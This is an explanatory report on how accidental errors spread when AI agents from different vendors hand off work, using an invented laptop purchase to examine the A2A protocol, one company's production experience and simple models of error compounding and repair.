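# Error propagation when AI agents from different vendors hand off work to each other

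## What it means for one vendor's agent to hand work to another's

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it carry out a task in steps. Companies buy agents from many suppliers, and these agents have begun to pass work to one another. For example, an office assistant from one company sends a purchase request to a procurement agent from a second, which places an order with the sales agent of a third. If one agent makes a mistake, the next may work from it with no sign that anything is wrong. Error propagation is the spread of a mistake, omission or misunderstanding from the agent where it began to later ones, where it may grow, shrink or stay the same. This report covers accidental errors between agents whose owners want the job done, not errors caused by an attacker.

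Much of the vocabulary here comes from *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote for the Australian government in August 2026. The report defines an agent by a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through the tools available to it (such as a web search, an order form or a payment system), observes the result and starts again. The surrounding software turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. A program that sends a single prompt to a language model and prints the answer is not an agent, because it has no such loop.

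The vendor is the company that built the agent. It may not have trained the underlying model, so agents from different vendors may run on the same one. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, and the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The deployer and the principal are often the same, but if a travel company offers its customers a booking agent, the company is the deployer and the customer is the principal.

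### An order for forty laptops

In this invented example, an employee asks the office assistant for 40 laptops, "delivered by Friday", for under 60,000 euros. The company's security department has to approve the laptop model before anyone orders it, but hasn't done so yet. Four agents then handle the request.

| Agent | Vendor | Acts for | Part in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | A | the employer | takes the request and passes it on |
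| Procurement agent | B | the employer | finds a supplier, agrees terms, places the order |
| Sales agent | C | the supplier | quotes a price, accepts the order, arranges delivery |
| Payment agent | D | the employer | pays the invoice |

The employer deploys three of these agents and built none of them. The assistant and the procurement agent come from different vendors but both work for the employer. The sales agent works for a different company, and its vendor is also different from the procurement agent's.

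### Handoffs, tool calls and conversations

In a handoff, one agent (the sender) passes unfinished work, and some responsibility for it, to another (the receiver). If the procurement agent only queries a stock database and uses the answer to continue its own work, that is a tool call, even if another agent answers the query. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes the two by ownership. Control moves to the specialist agent in a handoff, while the main agent keeps ownership of the reply when it uses a specialist as a tool. The software company Docker provides a separate command for each. According to Docker's *Handoff Tool*, one command delegates a sub-task and collects the result, and the other lets the receiving agent continue directly with the user.

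Agents can also converse without handing off work. The procurement agent and the sales agent may exchange twenty messages about price and warranty without either taking anything over. Once the sales agent accepts the order, the supplier's side becomes responsible for getting 40 laptops to the office. That acceptance turns the conversation into a handoff, though the message may look much like the earlier ones.

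A handoff transfers more than text. In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegating a task involves more than dividing it into pieces, because it also assigns authority and responsibility and so raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. In the laptop example, it helps to separate the content (40 units, the model, the budget), the state of the unfinished work (what the agents have done, what they have promised, what is pending) and the responsibility for carrying on.

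A handoff may not transfer content, state and responsibility together. The procurement agent may receive a perfect specification but not be told that an approval is outstanding, so it has the content without the state. Or the message may mention the approval when neither agent has the task of obtaining it, so the handoff transfers content and state but not responsibility. Sometimes the receiver takes responsibility for the whole job with only some of the facts.

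Hospitals faced this problem long before software developers did. *What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit* takes a standard definition from Cohen and colleagues, in which a handover is information about a patient that clinicians exchange alongside a transfer of control or responsibility. In *Handoffs, safety culture, and practices*, Lee, Phan and colleagues (2016) used survey data from 885 US hospitals and treated transfers of information, responsibility and accountability as separate. They point out that a doctor who is "just covering" can receive all the information and still regard the patient as someone else's. Their data are staff perceptions averaged by hospital, and hospitals that scored higher on one kind of transfer tended to score higher on the others. The survey therefore supports the idea that each kind matters for safety as staff see it,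 but it is weaker evidence on how often one fails while the others succeed.

Giving an agent responsibility for a task means, in practice, that the next step is now that agent's to take, and that if the agent doesn't take it, probably nobody will. Nobody can dismiss or sue an agent, so the people and organisations behind it still have to answer for the result. Tomašev and colleagues worry about how this arrangement will work in longer chains. They argue from organisational theory, not measurement, that an agent generally complies with any request that doesn't trip a safety rule, so a slight mismatch with the original intent can travel from the first agent to the third, with each one acting as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". This describes the laptop order rather well, because a request to buy laptops looks harmless and no safety filter will stop it for lacking a signature.

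### What a vendor boundary adds

Within a single system, a handoff can pass on nearly all the context. In OpenAI's development kit, the receiving agent gets the entire conversation history unless the developer chooses otherwise. Docker's handoff command reaches only agents in the same configuration file. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies about their practice, report that tightly scoped systems that route a customer's query to a specialist agent similarly pass on all the original context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

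When an agent receives work from another vendor's agent, it has only what the message contains. Open standards cover the connection, chiefly Agent2Agent (A2A) for exchanges between agents and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for linking an agent to tools and data, but they do not settle what information the sender should share. The sender's side sometimes has good reason to withhold information. The full history of the laptop request, for example, includes the 60,000 euro ceiling, which an employer would not want the supplier's sales agent to have during negotiations.

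The boundary also hides each side from the other, which Reid and colleagues call cross-organisational opacity. The buyer cannot inspect the design, configuration or current state of the supplier's agent. Each company's logs and monitoring cover only its own side, so the records of a failed order stay separate unless somebody has built a way to join them. There is less opacity between the assistant and the procurement agent, because the employer deploys both and can collect whatever logs the two vendors make available, though it may not be able to see how either vendor instructed its agent.

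Vendor A tests the assistant and vendor B tests the procurement agent, but quite possibly nobody has run the two together. A joint test requires both companies to cooperate. If they don't, Reid and colleagues suggest that a deployer build stand-ins for the agents it expects its own to work with and test against those, but they concede that the test's value depends heavily on the deployer's guesses about how the real agents work.

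Finally, neither side can undo an agreement alone. Some tasks are irreversible within a single company too; Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one. But a company that finds a mistake in an internal order can usually cancel it. Once a supplier has allocated stock or shipped goods, the buyer has to rely on the supplier's goodwill, a dispute clause or the courts, all of which work at human speed or slower.

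Reid and colleagues illustrate the point with an imagined purchase of server hardware. A buyer authorises its procurement agent to spend up to 20,000 dollars, and the agent negotiates with the seller's agent for several days. During the negotiation, the buyer notices that the limit should have been 10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the corrected figure, and the buyer is left with the marketplace's dispute process. The technical fault is small and ordinary, and a second check before signing would have caught it, but it is expensive because another company has already acted on the result.

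### Three settings, and who is on the other side

How much of this a deployer can control depends on the rules it shares with the other party. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

In the first, called singular governance, one organisation has authority over every agent. The paper's examples include an agent from the business software company ServiceNow that coordinates specialised agents across a customer's departments, and a trial in which the telephone company Telstra used agents to detect a network outage and move critical applications to healthy hardware. Such a system has no outside party, though its agents may still come from different vendors. The handoff from assistant to procurement agent in the laptop order is of this kind.

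In the second setting, federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under rules they have agreed on or a platform has set. Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate with suppliers within fixed limits. This is real delegation at scale, but the suppliers' side was still human when Reid and colleagues wrote in August 2026. The same was largely true of freight, where HappyRobot's agents negotiate rates with carriers by phone and email.

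That picture is already changing in places. Holland (2026) reports in *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement* that suppliers' bidding agents first interacted with buyers' agents on the Keelvar purchasing platform in December 2025, in 74 sourcing events. In July 2026 there were 1,420 such events, about 8 per cent of all events on the platform that month. Holland founded Keelvar, and the numbers are the company's own. They also vary widely from month to month, and the three-month average was nearer 670. More importantly, both sides use one vendor's platform, and suppliers encode their pricing rules in advance. A program that computes a quote from a rate card has far fewer chances to misread a request than an agent that works from free text, so growth on Keelvar is only weak evidence about handoffs between vendors.

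Advertising comes closer. In March 2026 the advertising technology companies PubMatic and Optable announced a link between their agents over a shared protocol (PPC Land, *Optable's Audience Agent plugs into PubMatic AgenticOS for privacy-safe ad buying*, 2026). Optable's agent assembles audiences from publishers' data to fit a campaign brief, and PubMatic's buyer agent queries those audiences. According to EMARKETER's *PubMatic and Optable turn agentic ad buying into live campaigns*, roughly 30 agent-run campaigns had gone through PubMatic, about half of them using this link. This looks more like a tool call than a handoff by OpenAI's test of ownership, because the buyer agent appears to keep ownership of the campaign throughout. MediaPost covered another live purchase, between a buyer agent from Scope3 and a seller agent from Swivel. A co-founder of each company made adjustments and gave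 approvals along the way.

The third setting is the open environment, where the only shared rules are the standards the parties happen to have adopted. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that appeared in January 2026, lets people run agents that check in to flights and deal with customer-service systems, and there is no register of which counterparts are acceptable. Payment companies are introducing some order. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which reached Australia the same month, allows some cardholders to authorise an agent to buy things, and lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made the purchase. The agent acts for the buyer, and the merchant does not need an agent of its own.

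Reid and colleagues hold that a company enters the second or third setting through its own deployment decisions, but their warning elsewhere in the report suggests that this is not always true. A firm may build a service for human customers and consider it entirely under its control, until a customer connects their own agent. The firm is then dealing with an agent it does not govern, without having decided to, and it has no reliable way to make the customer disclose the agent.

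The same consultations found that systems of deliberately connected agents were rare in mid-2026, and found no company that had linked agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. They covered a selection of firms in a fast-moving market, so the finding may soon be out of date. Still, the laptop order as a whole is somewhat more advanced than ordinary practice, even though most of its links resemble something already in use.

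### What goes wrong with the laptops

In the invented order, the assistant puts a wrong model number into its request, and every later agent processes that model without making an error of its own. The employee had mentioned early in the conversation that one laptop does not work with the office docking stations, but the procurement agent never receives this information. It does receive the information that security approval is missing, but only as a remark, and the order goes out anyway.

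The other two faults are differences of meaning. The employee takes "delivered by Friday" to mean that the laptops will be in the office by Friday, but the supplier's system counts an order as delivered when the carrier collects it. The price is under 60,000 euros on both sides, but the employer's limit includes tax and the supplier's quote does not. Both faults can occur without any agent malfunctioning, and checking each agent on its own would find nothing. The payment agent pays because it has an accepted order and a matching invoice.

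## What the agent-to-agent protocols carry and what they leave out

All five faults in the laptop order could pass through A2A, the open protocol for exchanges between agents, without producing an error message. Google contributed the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, in June 2025, and the current version, 1.0, dates from March 2026. A2A specifies how agents find each other, log in, exchange messages and report progress, but it largely leaves the content of the messages to the vendors.

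According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that has governed A2A since August 2026, the protocol standardises four objects. An Agent Card is a file that describes an agent and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work, a message carries what the agents send each other during the task, and an artifact is what the task produces. The design assumes that neither agent can see inside the other. The assistant gets the procurement agent's card, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not its tools, memory, model or plan. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* presents this as a goal, because agents can then collaborate without revealing how they work. This probably helps make the protocol acceptable to competing vendors. The opacity between organisations that Reid and colleagues describe is therefore part of the design.

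### The assistant's request, step by step

Suppose the employer has connected vendor A's assistant to vendor B's procurement agent through A2A 1.0. The assistant's software first fetches the procurement agent's card from a standard location on vendor B's server. The card lists the agent's skills, each with a short description and perhaps some sample requests. One skill might be "Buy equipment", with the sample "Order ten office chairs". The protocol fixes the card's format, but vendor B writes the contents and nobody has to test them. The format also has no field for what an agent doesn't do, so the assistant may be unable to tell from the card whether the procurement agent checks for a security approval before it orders.

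A vendor can digitally sign its card so that others can confirm it came from the domain it claims, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds infrastructure for agents. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from the software company API7, adds that a valid signature does not prove that the agent is safe or reliable. Each company also has to decide for itself whose signatures to accept.

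Next, the assistant logs in using one of the methods listed on the card, which can also require different permissions for different skills. AGNTCY explains that the specification requires the server to check authorisation on every operation, so a caller that asks for a list of tasks receives only the ones it may see. This protects vendor B's other customers. The login doesn't establish whether the employee behind the request may spend 60,000 euros, which depends on the employer's own rules.

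Google Cloud's *REST Resource* documentation says the assistant's message contains an identifier, a role and one or more parts, along with optional metadata and references to earlier tasks. A part can hold text, a file, a link or structured data. The message has no dedicated field for a deadline, a budget or an outstanding approval. It is valid whether the assistant puts "approval: pending" into structured data, mentions it in the last line of a paragraph or leaves it out.

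The role field is a little misleading here because it records only which side of the connection sent the message, and the requesting side has the role "user". The assistant's message to the procurement agent is therefore labeled "user", although the employee may never have seen it. If the assistant has changed "by Friday" to "around Friday", the standard fields don't show that an agent reworded the request.

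*Life of a Task*, a page of the A2A documentation, describes two ways for the procurement agent to reply. It can answer a quick question with a plain message, which ends the exchange. For longer work, it opens a task, which moves through a fixed set of states.

| State | In the laptop order | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The procurement agent's server has taken in the request | Whether the agent has understood it |
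| Working | The agent is looking for a supplier | Whether it is looking for the right laptop |
| Input required | The agent has paused to ask a question | Whether it will notice every point on which it ought to ask |
| Authorisation required | The agent has paused until it gets access or permission | Which permissions the employer's rules demand |
| Rejected, failed or cancelled | The work has stopped | What the agent had already done by then |
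| Completed | The agent reports that it has finished | Whether the employee wanted this result |

"Input required" is the state most likely to stop an error. An agent that is unsure about a request can send back a question in a form the other vendor's software will recognise, so it has less reason to guess. This only helps if the agent is unsure, and the procurement agent has no reason to question the wrong model number in the assistant's request, because that number belongs to a real laptop.

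Messages and tasks can also carry a context identifier, which groups everything that belongs to one piece of business. An earlier version of the same documentation, the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, explains that the receiving agent issues the identifier in its first reply, and that an agent running on a language model can use it to manage what information the model is given. If the assistant writes the next day to change 40 laptops to 45, the identifier lets the procurement agent connect the change with the order. The identifier doesn't carry earlier conversations, so what the employee said about docking stations before the first message stays in the assistant's own records. Google Cloud notes in its reference for tasks that the receiving server creates the identifier. The procurement agent's later exchange with the sales agent will therefore normally have a different one, and the vendors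 have to link the two themselves.

When the procurement agent judges its work finished, it attaches an artifact, such as an order confirmation, and sets the task to "completed". A2A has no step at which the assistant compares the confirmation with the request and accepts or refuses it, so an employer that wants such a step has to build it.

### Who owns the meaning of an answer

Many systems use A2A alongside MCP, the standard for tools and data. The two can be hard to tell apart, since in both cases an agent sends a request and gets something back. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data platform, distinguish them by whether the requester or the responder decides what the answer means. Rachel Neriya Schifter describes their system in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (August 2026). In their system, an MCP server returns rows of data, and the agent that asked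 interprets them. Over A2A, the agent that answers chooses which tables to combine and how to define the quantity requested.

In the laptop order, the procurement agent might query the supplier's price list through MCP. It would get back a price and perhaps a column for tax, and would have to add them up itself. If it instead asks the sales agent what 40 laptops would cost, it gets a single figure, and the sales agent has already decided whether to include tax, inside a system the buyer can't inspect. The procurement agent can make a mistake either way, but with the price list it still has the raw data, so somebody can go back and check the sum.

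This is Eon's working rule, and vendors don't have to follow it. A company can put an agent behind an MCP server, so what looks like plain data may include the agent's interpretation.

### What Eon had to add

Buzz, Eon's assistant, answers plain-language questions using a company's cloud inventory, customer records, support desk and call transcripts. It began as one agent and grew into a router that passes each question to a specialist agent and assembles the reply. About twenty specialists run inside the same service, where ordinary function calls are enough. Eon adopted A2A for agents that had to run elsewhere. One holds credentials for live systems that Buzz should not have, and another, the Eon agent, maintains the definitions of a company's data and changes on its own schedule. Eon also wanted customers to be able to connect agents built by their own teams, whose code Eon would never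 see. Schifter writes that custom connections would have worked for Eon's own agents, but that agents built by outsiders need a contract that neither side wrote specifically for the other.

The Agent Card was the most useful part of the protocol. Eon's software converts the skills and sample questions on a card into a tool description, which the routing model uses to choose an agent for each question. The work an agent receives therefore depends on how its vendor describes it, and if the vendor overstates what the agent can do, the agent will presumably receive questions it answers badly. Eon added a switch that sets whether the router may choose an agent or a user has to name it.

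The protocol gave Eon no standard place to state who was asking. Different teams and regions at Eon can legitimately define "active customer" differently, so an agent that doesn't know who asked may apply the wrong definition. Without the user's identity, the remote agent answers as if software had asked. Eon's engineers worked around this by writing the user and session into the context identifier, which the remote agent parses. The Eon agent then reads the data catalogue with that user's access rights.

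The trick works because Eon owns both ends. Version 1.0 advises clients not to supply their own context identifier unless they understand how the other side will process it, and between two vendors they often won't. A2A's omission of identity is partly deliberate. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that the protocol relies on the web's usual login mechanisms instead of carrying identity in the message. Those mechanisms work well enough for one connection, but it is less clear what should happen when the receiver contacts another agent. *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*, subtitled "Two Hops Is Where the User Dies", asks whose credentials a request carries when it reaches the final system (Trent, 2026). In the laptop order, the second hop leads to the supplier. The sales agent has little need for the employee's name, but it needs to know that the order comes from somebody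 entitled to place it.

Schifter calls provenance the biggest gap that Eon hit. Her example is the answer "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week". To check that number, a colleague would need to know at least which data the agent used, what it counted as success and when the week began. A2A delivers the sentence but has no standard field for these details, so Eon wrote an extension, DataContext, which accompanies the text of the answer.

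Extensions are an official part of A2A. An agent declares an extension by a unique name, and the client turns it on with a line in its request, but both sides have to support it. If the procurement agent sends DataContext and the assistant's vendor has never implemented it, the employee still gets a number without its context. Getting every vendor to adopt the same extension is much the same problem as getting them to adopt the protocol was.

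The Eon account comes from one company, contains no error rates and appeared on the website of the foundation that governs A2A. Its appearance there makes its criticisms more credible, if anything, because they come from a satisfied user. Schifter writes that Eon would choose the protocol again. The identity workaround is weaker evidence about links between vendors, since it depends on Eon controlling both agents.

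### When one side upgrades

Two agents that both use A2A can still be unable to read each other's messages if they use different versions, because version 1.0 changed the format. In version 0.3, each part of a message had a "kind" label giving its type. Version 1.0 dropped the label, so software must now infer the type from which field is present. It also renamed the state "working" to "TASK_STATE_WORKING" and the operation "message/send" to "SendMessage". The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* (2026), a guide by Rohit Ghumare, warns that these changes affect every program written to read the old format.

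A team that owns all the agents can upgrade them together. Vendors A and B have separate release schedules, so for some months the employer may have some agents using the old format and others using the new one. Often this causes an immediate, easily noticed error, because an old server won't recognise the name of a new operation.

A status update in the new format can cause a less visible failure if it reaches an assistant that expects the old format, even when neither language model makes a mistake. The assistant is waiting for "completed" but receives "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED". If its programmer wrote a simple comparison, the two strings don't match and the assistant keeps waiting. After a day it sends the request again as a new task, and the employer now has 80 laptops on order.

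The protocol's developers anticipated much of this. A client can state its protocol version in a header, a line sent with the request. If the header is missing, the server assumes version 0.3, according to *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.CR1 Released*, from the Java software project Quarkus (an SDK is a kit of ready-made code for developers). *The A2A 1.0 Milestone*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a compatibility layer in the Go and Python kits for new clients that delegate to old servers. In a talk at AGNTCon+MCPCon Europe, two of the protocol's maintainers also presented a way to version each of an agent's interfaces separately, so that a vendor can migrate gradually.

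But the kits weren't released together. The JavaScript one reached version 1.0 in July 2026, four months after the specification froze, and Ghumare advises developers to plan around that delay. Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.0.0.Alpha1* announced that the first trial release for Java deliberately dropped support for 0.3, though later releases restored it. Eon itself was still on 0.3 in August. Version mismatches will therefore probably continue for a while, but they are easier to handle than the other problems here because developers can test for them in advance.

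### How widely companies use A2A

Lumar, a website analysis company, reported in its page *A2A agent card* that more than 150 organisations supported A2A in July 2026 and that Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offered it in their agent platforms. It also reported that public agent cards were still rare on the open web.

The most detailed counts come from API Evangelist and APIs.io, related websites that look for cards companies publish, and these counts have risen quickly. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), an AI-generated report from August, found 65 organisations with a card, but a client following the standard could read the cards of only ten. By 16 September, *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry* (2026) listed 226 cards and graded 160 of them as conformant. A later version of the catalogue, *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, lists 421 providers and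 258 conformant cards. In November, Lane's *X Has A Docs Platform Agent Card. What Reddit And Meta Publish* (2026) reported 934 conformant cards.

The number of published cards has probably grown, but the conformity figures are less reliable. APIs.io admitted in September that 52 of its 226 grades had been wrong, 46 of them too harsh, so part of the improvement since August may come from better grading. The checks also may not fit version 1.0. Of the 56 cards that failed in September, 53 lacked a field for the protocol version. Eon's sample card gives the version separately for each interface, inside a list named "supportedInterfaces", and Ghumare confirms that this list is the 1.0 format. If APIs.io looks for the version only at the top level of the card, it will fail some cards for following the current standard. The catalogue page lists "supportedInterfaces" as an error.

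A card is also weak evidence that an agent does any work. Most of the companies that Lane (2026) examined for a series of articles publish a generic card with a single skill, which their documentation host serves for them. He treats the digital marketplace OpenSea as an exception in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*. But companies that connect agents privately have no reason to publish a card, so the counts miss links like the one between the assistant and the procurement agent. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Maintainer Roundtable at AGNTCon*, from October 2026, reported that enterprises were still experimenting, which fits what Reid and colleagues heard from the companies they consulted.

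### An earlier attempt to standardise meaning

A2A specifies less about the meaning of messages than its best-known predecessor, the agent message language produced by the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA). Companies and research groups set up FIPA in 1996. In its language, every message had a type, such as "inform", "request" or "propose", with a formal definition. An agent could properly send "inform" only if it believed the statement and wanted the receiver to believe it too. Another field named the ontology, a shared dictionary that fixed what the terms in the message meant. A2A messages have no standard field for the message type or the ontology.

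FIPA became a standards committee of the IEEE Computer Society in 2005. Academic researchers used its language widely, but FIPA never won the commercial support its founders had hoped for. One difficulty was that the language's definitions referred to agents' beliefs and intentions. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that nobody can look inside another company's agent to see what it believes, so nobody could test whether an agent complied. Shared dictionaries also took a lot of work to write and keep up to date, and ordinary web services gave companies much of what they needed without them.

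Language models can usually make sense of a request without a dictionary. The standards body Ecma International relied on this ability when it adopted the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) in December 2025. NLIP defines a common envelope for messages in ordinary language and other formats, and leaves the receiver to work out what they mean. This takes far less work than FIPA's approach, but a language model will nearly always settle on some interpretation of "delivered by Friday" and carry on, where software that lacked the right dictionary would typically have stopped.

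MCP and A2A belong to the same foundation, which should make it easier to develop them together. Current standards work concentrates more on identity than on meaning. *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (Trujillo, 2026) proposes certificates for agents and explicit authorisation for dealings between organisations. It is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Another draft, *OpenA2A AIP* (2026), adds a trust score whose inputs an agent cannot report for itself. Both are proposals, not standards, and are mainly relevant to tracing a failure to its source, which a later section covers.

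### Does a common protocol solve interoperability?

A2A largely solves the problem of connecting agents. If ten vendors each had to build a separate link to every other, they would need 45 links, and each could introduce its own errors. With a common protocol, each vendor writes one interface. Without a shared contract, Eon's customers could not have added their own agents at all. A2A also removes many failures in delivery and format.

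Agents that exchange valid messages can still get the laptop order wrong. The model number is in the right format but refers to the wrong machine, and a signature would only prove who sent the message. Validation is more useful for catching missing information. The two vendors could agree on a purchase request with a required approval field, and the procurement agent's software could refuse any request without it. That would help with the security approval, as long as the assistant fills in the field truthfully and the software blocks the order if the answer is "pending". It would not help with the docking stations, because whoever designs a general purchase form is unlikely to think of them.

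Differences of meaning are harder to catch through validation. A "delivery date" field containing Friday's date will pass validation at both companies even if they mean different things by "delivery". The companies have to agree on a definition and on a way to check that both agents apply it. They have to write this agreement themselves, though A2A can transport it and A2A extensions provide a place to put it.

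Making agents easier to connect may even increase the total number of errors, because it encourages people to link agents that nobody has tested together. An administrator at one of Eon's customers can add an agent to Buzz by pasting in a web address and credentials, and the router may send it the next question.

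## When an error grows along a chain and when it fades

The common argument that long chains of agents are bound to be unreliable depends on three assumptions: errors occur independently at each step, any single error spoils the result, and no later agent repairs an earlier mistake. Under these assumptions, if each of five agents does its part correctly 95 per cent of the time, the chain succeeds in 0.95⁵ of cases, or about 77 per cent. With twenty steps the figure is about 36 per cent. These figures describe a real chain only if all three assumptions hold.

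*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a paper on how long language models can keep a task going, starts from similar assumptions but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. If p is the accuracy per step, a model completes t steps with probability pᵗ, so it has a 50 per cent chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is about 13 steps at 95 per cent accuracy and 69 at 99 per cent, so a small improvement per step allows a much longer chain. The paper then drops these assumptions, because real models don't keep a constant accuracy over a long task and may correct their mistakes.

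### Do the premises hold?

The most direct test comes from *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a set of long tasks in which an agent operates software services and later steps depend on earlier ones. Each segment of a task is also a separate task, so the multiplication argument's predictions can be compared with actual results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 per cent of the single segments. If the multiplication argument held, it would complete about 35 per cent of the twenty-segment chains, but it completed 72.7 per cent. In the pooled results, prediction and outcome agreed almost exactly for chains of two segments and differed by 33 percentage points for chains of twenty.

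Part of the gap comes from the grading. A chain passes if the final answer, the final state and any earlier results that later steps depend on are right. It can therefore pass even if an agent botches an intermediate check that no later step uses. *APIFlow-Bench* treats this as an artefact, but an employer would grade a laptop order similarly. A misspelt greeting in the message to the supplier is an error, but the right laptops still arrive. So the premise that any error is fatal is too strong, to a degree that depends on the task.

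A chain can be more accurate when its agents' errors are correlated than when they are independent. Suppose that 5 out of 100 orders are so ambiguous that every agent gets them wrong, and that every agent gets the other 95 right. Each agent is then 95 per cent accurate, and so is a chain of any length, because the errors all fall on the same orders. But no agent in such a chain can catch another's mistake, which matters a good deal when vendors build on the same models.

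The evidence on repair is mixed. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which covers agents in three domains, an agent rarely notices its first mistake or recovers from it, and usually continues from a corrupted state until the run ends. The same paper holds that errors are no more frequent in long runs but go unreversed, so its findings don't clearly support the multiplication argument. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It describes runs that tend either to go fine or to derail badly. This would explain how GPT-5.5 can do far better than predicted on average even though the runs that go wrong don't recover.

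### A model that allows for repair

A slightly larger model drops the assumption that nobody corrects anything. Let q be the chance that the work is wrong when an agent passes it on, e the chance that the next agent spoils correct work, and c the chance that it repairs work that was already wrong. Wrong work stays wrong with probability 1 − c, and correct work goes wrong with probability e. After the next agent, the chance of error is therefore:

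next q = q(1 − c) + (1 − q)e

If the request is correct at the start and e is 5 per cent, q is 5 per cent after the first agent. With c at 30 per cent, q rises to 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 8.25 per cent, after the second agent. The table continues the calculation for three values of c.

| Agents in the chain | Wrong with no repair | Wrong with c = 10% | Wrong with c = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
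| 3 | 14.3% | 12.9% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 18.5% | 12.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 26.8% | 14.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 32.0% | 14.3% |

With no repair, the model gives the same result as multiplication, and a long enough chain almost certainly fails. With repair, q levels off where agents spoil and repair equal amounts of work. There, qc = (1 − q)e, so q = e/(e + c), which is about 14.3 per cent when e is 5 per cent and c is 30 per cent. The chance of error grows from one agent to the next if it starts below this level and shrinks if it starts above. A chain can therefore improve work that is certainly wrong at the start. With the same e and c, three agents reduce q from 100 per cent to 70, then 50.5, then about 38.

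The wrong model number in the laptop order is such a case, since the assistant passes it on at the start and three agents remain. But a repair rate of 30 per cent is far too high here. The number belongs to a real laptop and no later agent has anything to check it against, so c is close to zero at every handoff and the wrong laptops almost certainly reach the office. If the supplier had quoted 80,000 euros, the procurement agent could have compared the quote with the 60,000 euro limit, and c would have been high. The same agent can have very different values of c for different errors, depending on what information it can check them against.

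Reid and colleagues similarly say that agents do well at software partly because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. They contrast this with long-range planning, where there is often nothing to check a plan against and early errors compound over the later steps.

The repair rate can also fall along the chain. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures in financial reports that four agents produced in sequence. The first agent extracted numbers from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote the text and the fourth reviewed it. A program that compared figures with the correct data caught 75.4 per cent of the errors after the first agent, 51.7 per cent after the second and 10.7 per cent after the third. In their example, a wrong cost of 71.2 billion dollars becomes an 8.3 per cent increase and then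 a sentence about cost pressure at Boeing, which leaves much less to compare with the source.

When nobody checked the figures, 60.7 per cent of the planted errors survived into the final report. The checking program had the correct figures, which a receiving agent usually doesn't, so it probably caught more errors than an ordinary agent would. The three checks together caught 76.9 per cent, hardly more than the first check alone. They would have caught about 89 per cent if they had missed errors independently. Because they tended to miss the same errors, adding a second copy of the same check does little good.

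Neither e nor c is easy to measure. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an experiment in which a booking agent had instructions to use the wrong destination. A teammate's message pointing out the mistake mentioned that destination, and the automated judge counted the message as a new error. Counting corrections as errors makes e look too high and c too low.

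The model's e also includes cases in which the receiver gets a correct answer and replaces it with a wrong one. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, object to earlier methods in which risk from a sender can only raise the receiver's risk. For each exchange in a finished run, their method estimates the effect on the receiver of a correct sender and of an incorrect one, then weights the two effects by the chance that the sender was wrong. A negative effect for an incorrect sender means that the receiver probably caught the mistake.

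This raised the method's score for telling wrong final answers from right ones by about 0.05 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain is modest, and the experiments used only small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, but the result supports keeping e and c separate, as the correction model does.

### Why the damage can grow anyway

The correction model gives the chance that the work is wrong, but the cost of a mistake can keep rising after that chance has levelled off. At first the wrong model number is in one message, and the employee could fix it by editing a line. After delivery, someone has to send back 40 laptops, reverse a paid invoice and place a new order, while the staff who needed the laptops wait. With invented figures, a 14 per cent chance of error costs about 3 euros on average when the correction costs 20 euros, and 840 euros when the return costs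 6,000.

Errors also tend to surface late. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded hops between an error's origin and its first symptom. A hop doesn't always involve a new agent. Usually, a false belief entered one agent's record of the task, and that agent sent it to another, which acted on it. In one group of these runs, fabricated facts surfaced after a median of five steps and misread observations after 8.5. Because all the runs had failed, they can't be used to estimate how often errors fade. They do suggest that by the time somebody notices an error, several actions will already depend on it.

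Xie, Zhu and colleagues, in *From Spark to Fire* (March 2026), call the growing difficulty of correction "consensus inertia". They corrected a false claim at the second, fourth or sixth step of a team's work and found that an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds, respectively, had used it by then. These averages are weaker evidence than they look, because this count will nearly always rise when the correction comes later. The explanation is more persuasive. Later work treats the claim as a settled requirement, so a late correction contradicts everything built on it as well as the original statement.

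### Predicting the spread from each agent's response

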